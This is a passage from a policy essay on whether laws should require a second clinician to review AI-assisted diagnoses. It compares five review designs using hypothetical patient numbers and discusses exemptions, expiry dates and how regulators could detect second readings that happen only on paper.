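Britain's staff shortage varies by place, from 16% in south-east Scotland to 50% in northern Scotland, and averages 43% in small acute hospitals. Remote reading can help these hospitals with images, but it may not add much capacity nationally. About three in ten NHS radiologists also work part-time for companies that read scans remotely, so a hospital that buys a second reading may be buying the spare time of another hospital's radiologists. Nine in ten department heads also worry that outsourced reports create extra work, such as rechecking.

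A hospital with no second reader could comply by switching off its AI, which might well harm its patients. In the German study, a radiologist without AI found about a fifth fewer cancers than one with it. A waiver should therefore let such a hospital continue to use AI with one clinician, at least where the AI has proved effective for that diagnosis. The waiver should also expire, so that the hospital has a reason to arrange remote reading or recruit a second reader.

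When a diagnosis depends on touching or interviewing the patient, a remote clinician may be able to ask new questions by video but can't feel a swollen abdomen, so a waiver for these cases would sometimes have to last longer.

### Five designs for 10,000 cases

Given these limits, how much protection would a narrower rule lose? Consider a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. A clinician with access to AI misses 20 of them. A second clinician catches 40% of the missed cases they review. In 500 cases, the AI flags something and the first clinician disagrees, including 15 of the 20 misses. In the other five misses, both the clinician and the AI miss the disease.

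The second clinician also raises false alarms. Assume that they wrongly flag 10% of the healthy patients in the disagreement group, where the AI has found something suspicious, and 2% of the other healthy patients. Assume also that the first clinician cleared every healthy patient, so the table shows only the false alarms that the second clinician adds.

| Design | Cases read again | Misses among them | Misses found | Extra false alarms |
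|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | 20 | 8 | 237 |
| High-stakes diagnoses only | 2,000 | 10 | 4 | 47 |
| Doctor and AI disagree | 500 | 15 | 6 | 49 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 2 | About 1 | 24 |
| Patient request | 300 | About 2 | About 1 | 7 |

The high-stakes row assumes that a fifth of the cases contain half of the misses. The last row assumes that 3% of patients ask for a second opinion and that their diagnoses are three times as likely to be wrong.

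#### Reading every case

Having a second clinician read every case finds the most disease, but most of the benefit comes from the 500 cases where the first clinician and the AI disagree. The other 9,500 readings find only two more patients and raise 188 false alarms. They may find fewer than two, because a disease that both a clinician and an AI have missed is probably harder to see, so the second clinician may find fewer than 40% of such cases.

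The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide which cases to send, so a hospital can't avoid a second reading by adjusting its software or calling a case routine. Mammograms take a minute each to read, and a health service with enough readers might decide that detecting two extra cancers is worth 9,500 minutes, or about 160 hours. For CT scans at 12 minutes each, the same two diagnoses would take 1,900 hours.

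#### High-stakes diagnoses

How well this design works depends on what "high-stakes" means. If it means diagnoses that lead to major surgery or a dangerous drug, the second clinician mostly sees patients whom the first has already diagnosed. The rule would then prevent some needless treatment but find none of the 20 misses. To find misses, the rule has to select patients by the disease a doctor suspects or needs to rule out, before anyone gives an answer.

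Such a definition also works for diagnoses made in conversation, where there may be no separate AI opinion to compare with the doctor's. For instance, a law could require a second assessment for every patient with sudden weakness on one side, even if the first doctor thinks the cause is harmless. Legislators would need to update the list, and the Spanish result for first-time attenders suggests they should test each entry against records of past errors.

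#### Disagreements between doctor and AI

This design finds six of the eight patients and needs a twentieth of the readings. It raises about eight false alarms per patient found, compared with about 30 if every case has a second reading.

The narrower rule works only if the AI flags what the doctor missed. If the AI had flagged only five of the 20 misses, a second reader who checked only the disagreements would find two of those patients, while one who checked every case would still find eight. An AI that makes the same mistakes as doctors is therefore much less useful for choosing which cases to check, however accurate it is on average.

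As Kempt and Nagel suggest, the doctor must also record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, a busy doctor could avoid a second reading by agreeing with the software. The hospital could also reduce disagreements by setting the software to flag fewer patients, so a regulator would have to fix that setting in advance.

Second readers may also perform worse when cases reach them one at a time rather than in batches. In the American study of batches, radiologists raised false alarms on 15.5% of the first examinations in a batch but on 10.5% of those read after three in a row, with little change in sensitivity. These figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the examinations. If the effect is real, a service could collect non-urgent disagreements and have someone read them in one batch.

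#### A random sample

Random selection is a poor way to protect individual patients, because it finds about one miss per 1,250 readings, the same rate as reading everything. But it can reveal errors the doctor and the AI share, which a disagreement rule misses because nobody looks again when the two agree.

One sample of 1,000 cases would usually turn up no misses shared by the doctor and the AI. It would contain an average of 0.5 such misses, and the second clinician would find only about 40% of them. If 100 hospitals each checked 1,000 cases, they would find about 20. At a 40% detection rate, that implies around 50 shared misses in the combined sample, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 77. A regulator that knew the detection rate could then judge whether cases where the doctor and the AI agree are safe enough to go unchecked.

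A service could combine the two designs by reading all 500 disagreements and a random 500 of the remaining cases. This would take a tenth of the readings that a universal rule requires and still find about six patients. The random readings would almost never directly help the patients involved, but over time they would show whether the disagreement rule was missing too much.

#### Patient request

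Second opinions given only when patients request them catch few missed diagnoses, but they take the least staff time. They can be useful alongside another design, particularly for diagnoses made in conversation, because patients may know that a doctor misunderstood them or left out an important symptom.

### Expiry dates and exemptions

AI systems change much faster than most laws, and the best of these designs may change with them. An expiry date would end the rule after a set period unless legislators renewed it, so they would have to look at new evidence. Most American states failed to do this with their lists of operations that required a second opinion.

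The rule's expiry date has to leave time for the research to finish. EDITH's count of interval cancers won't be complete before the end of 2031, so a three-year rule passed in 2027 would expire too early. Legislators would also have to decide whether the rule ends or continues if they haven't voted by that date, because the side that prefers the default could get its way by delaying the vote.

An exemption based on evidence could come sooner and apply only where the evidence is good. To get one, a developer or health service would have to show that one clinician using a particular AI system did as well as two clinicians at a particular diagnosis. The FDA already approves some alternatives to its mammography standards, which it lists on its page *Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) and MQSA Program*. The 26th, from July 2025, concerns only the wording of reports on breast density, and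 removing a second reader would need much stronger evidence.

A single hospital could rarely provide the evidence for an exemption. Suppose two clinicians miss the disease in 20 of every 10,000 patients, and the regulator accepts up to 20% more misses, the margin that MASAI used for interval cancers. If one clinician with AI actually does as well as two clinicians, a trial would need about 236,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is within that margin. A trial of a better system could succeed with fewer patients, as MASAI did. Exemptions should therefore depend on large trials of a product, and each hospital should then show that it uses the product as the trials did.

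An exemption would also need to end, or at least be reviewed, when the manufacturer changes the software or a hospital uses it on different equipment or patients. Somebody has to notice such changes, but most radiology departments lack the staff and systems to keep evaluating the AI they use, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026). An exemption would move some work from second readings to monitoring, and a hospital that couldn't do the monitoring should not get one.

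### How to detect a check that exists only on paper

Under a badly written law, a second clinician could comply by signing hundreds of results without looking at the images. The most pessimistic forecast in the paper by Beger and colleagues is of a large remote workforce that checks AI output at high speed for little more than a trainee's pay. A strict rule with no funding for specialists could help create such jobs.

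In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They also distinguish checking individual results from monitoring the whole system over time and enforcing the rules. A second-reading rule provides only the checking of individual results, so a regulator would need other ways to find out whether the second readings were real.

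A quick reading is weak evidence of carelessness. In *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, readers typically spent 25 seconds on a mammogram that all of them considered clear. They typically spent 48 seconds on a cancer they missed, compared with 32 seconds on a healthy woman's mammogram. A reader who spends two seconds on every case still deserves an inspection, but one who wants to escape notice can leave each image open for longer.

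Agreement rates are more informative if the regulator looks at enough cases. Suppose a careful second clinician disagrees with 5% of first opinions. The chance of 20 agreements in a row is 36%, which proves nothing, but the chance of 100 in a row is only 0.6%. If careful clinicians disagree with just 1%, it takes about 500 agreements in a row to be similarly suspicious. But a regulator that punished agreement would encourage clinicians to invent disagreements, which would cause needless tests.

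The most direct way to test the second clinician is to slip old cases with known outcomes into their work. If careful readers find 40% of past misses, a careful reader given ten of them has a 0.6% chance of finding none. The regulator could also attach a wrong AI result to some old cases to see whether the reader follows it. The test cases must look like current ones, and the software must keep them out of patients' records. Some test cases should be healthy patients, so that a reader can't pass by flagging everyone.

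Automatic records can show whether the second clinician gave an opinion before opening the first clinician's opinion or the AI's result. For a diagnosis made in conversation, an inspector could use actors playing patients with a known illness or ask the clinician to assess an old transcript. Actors would test whether the clinician asks new questions, but each would take an appointment that a patient could have used, so a regulator could run far fewer of these tests than tests using old scans.
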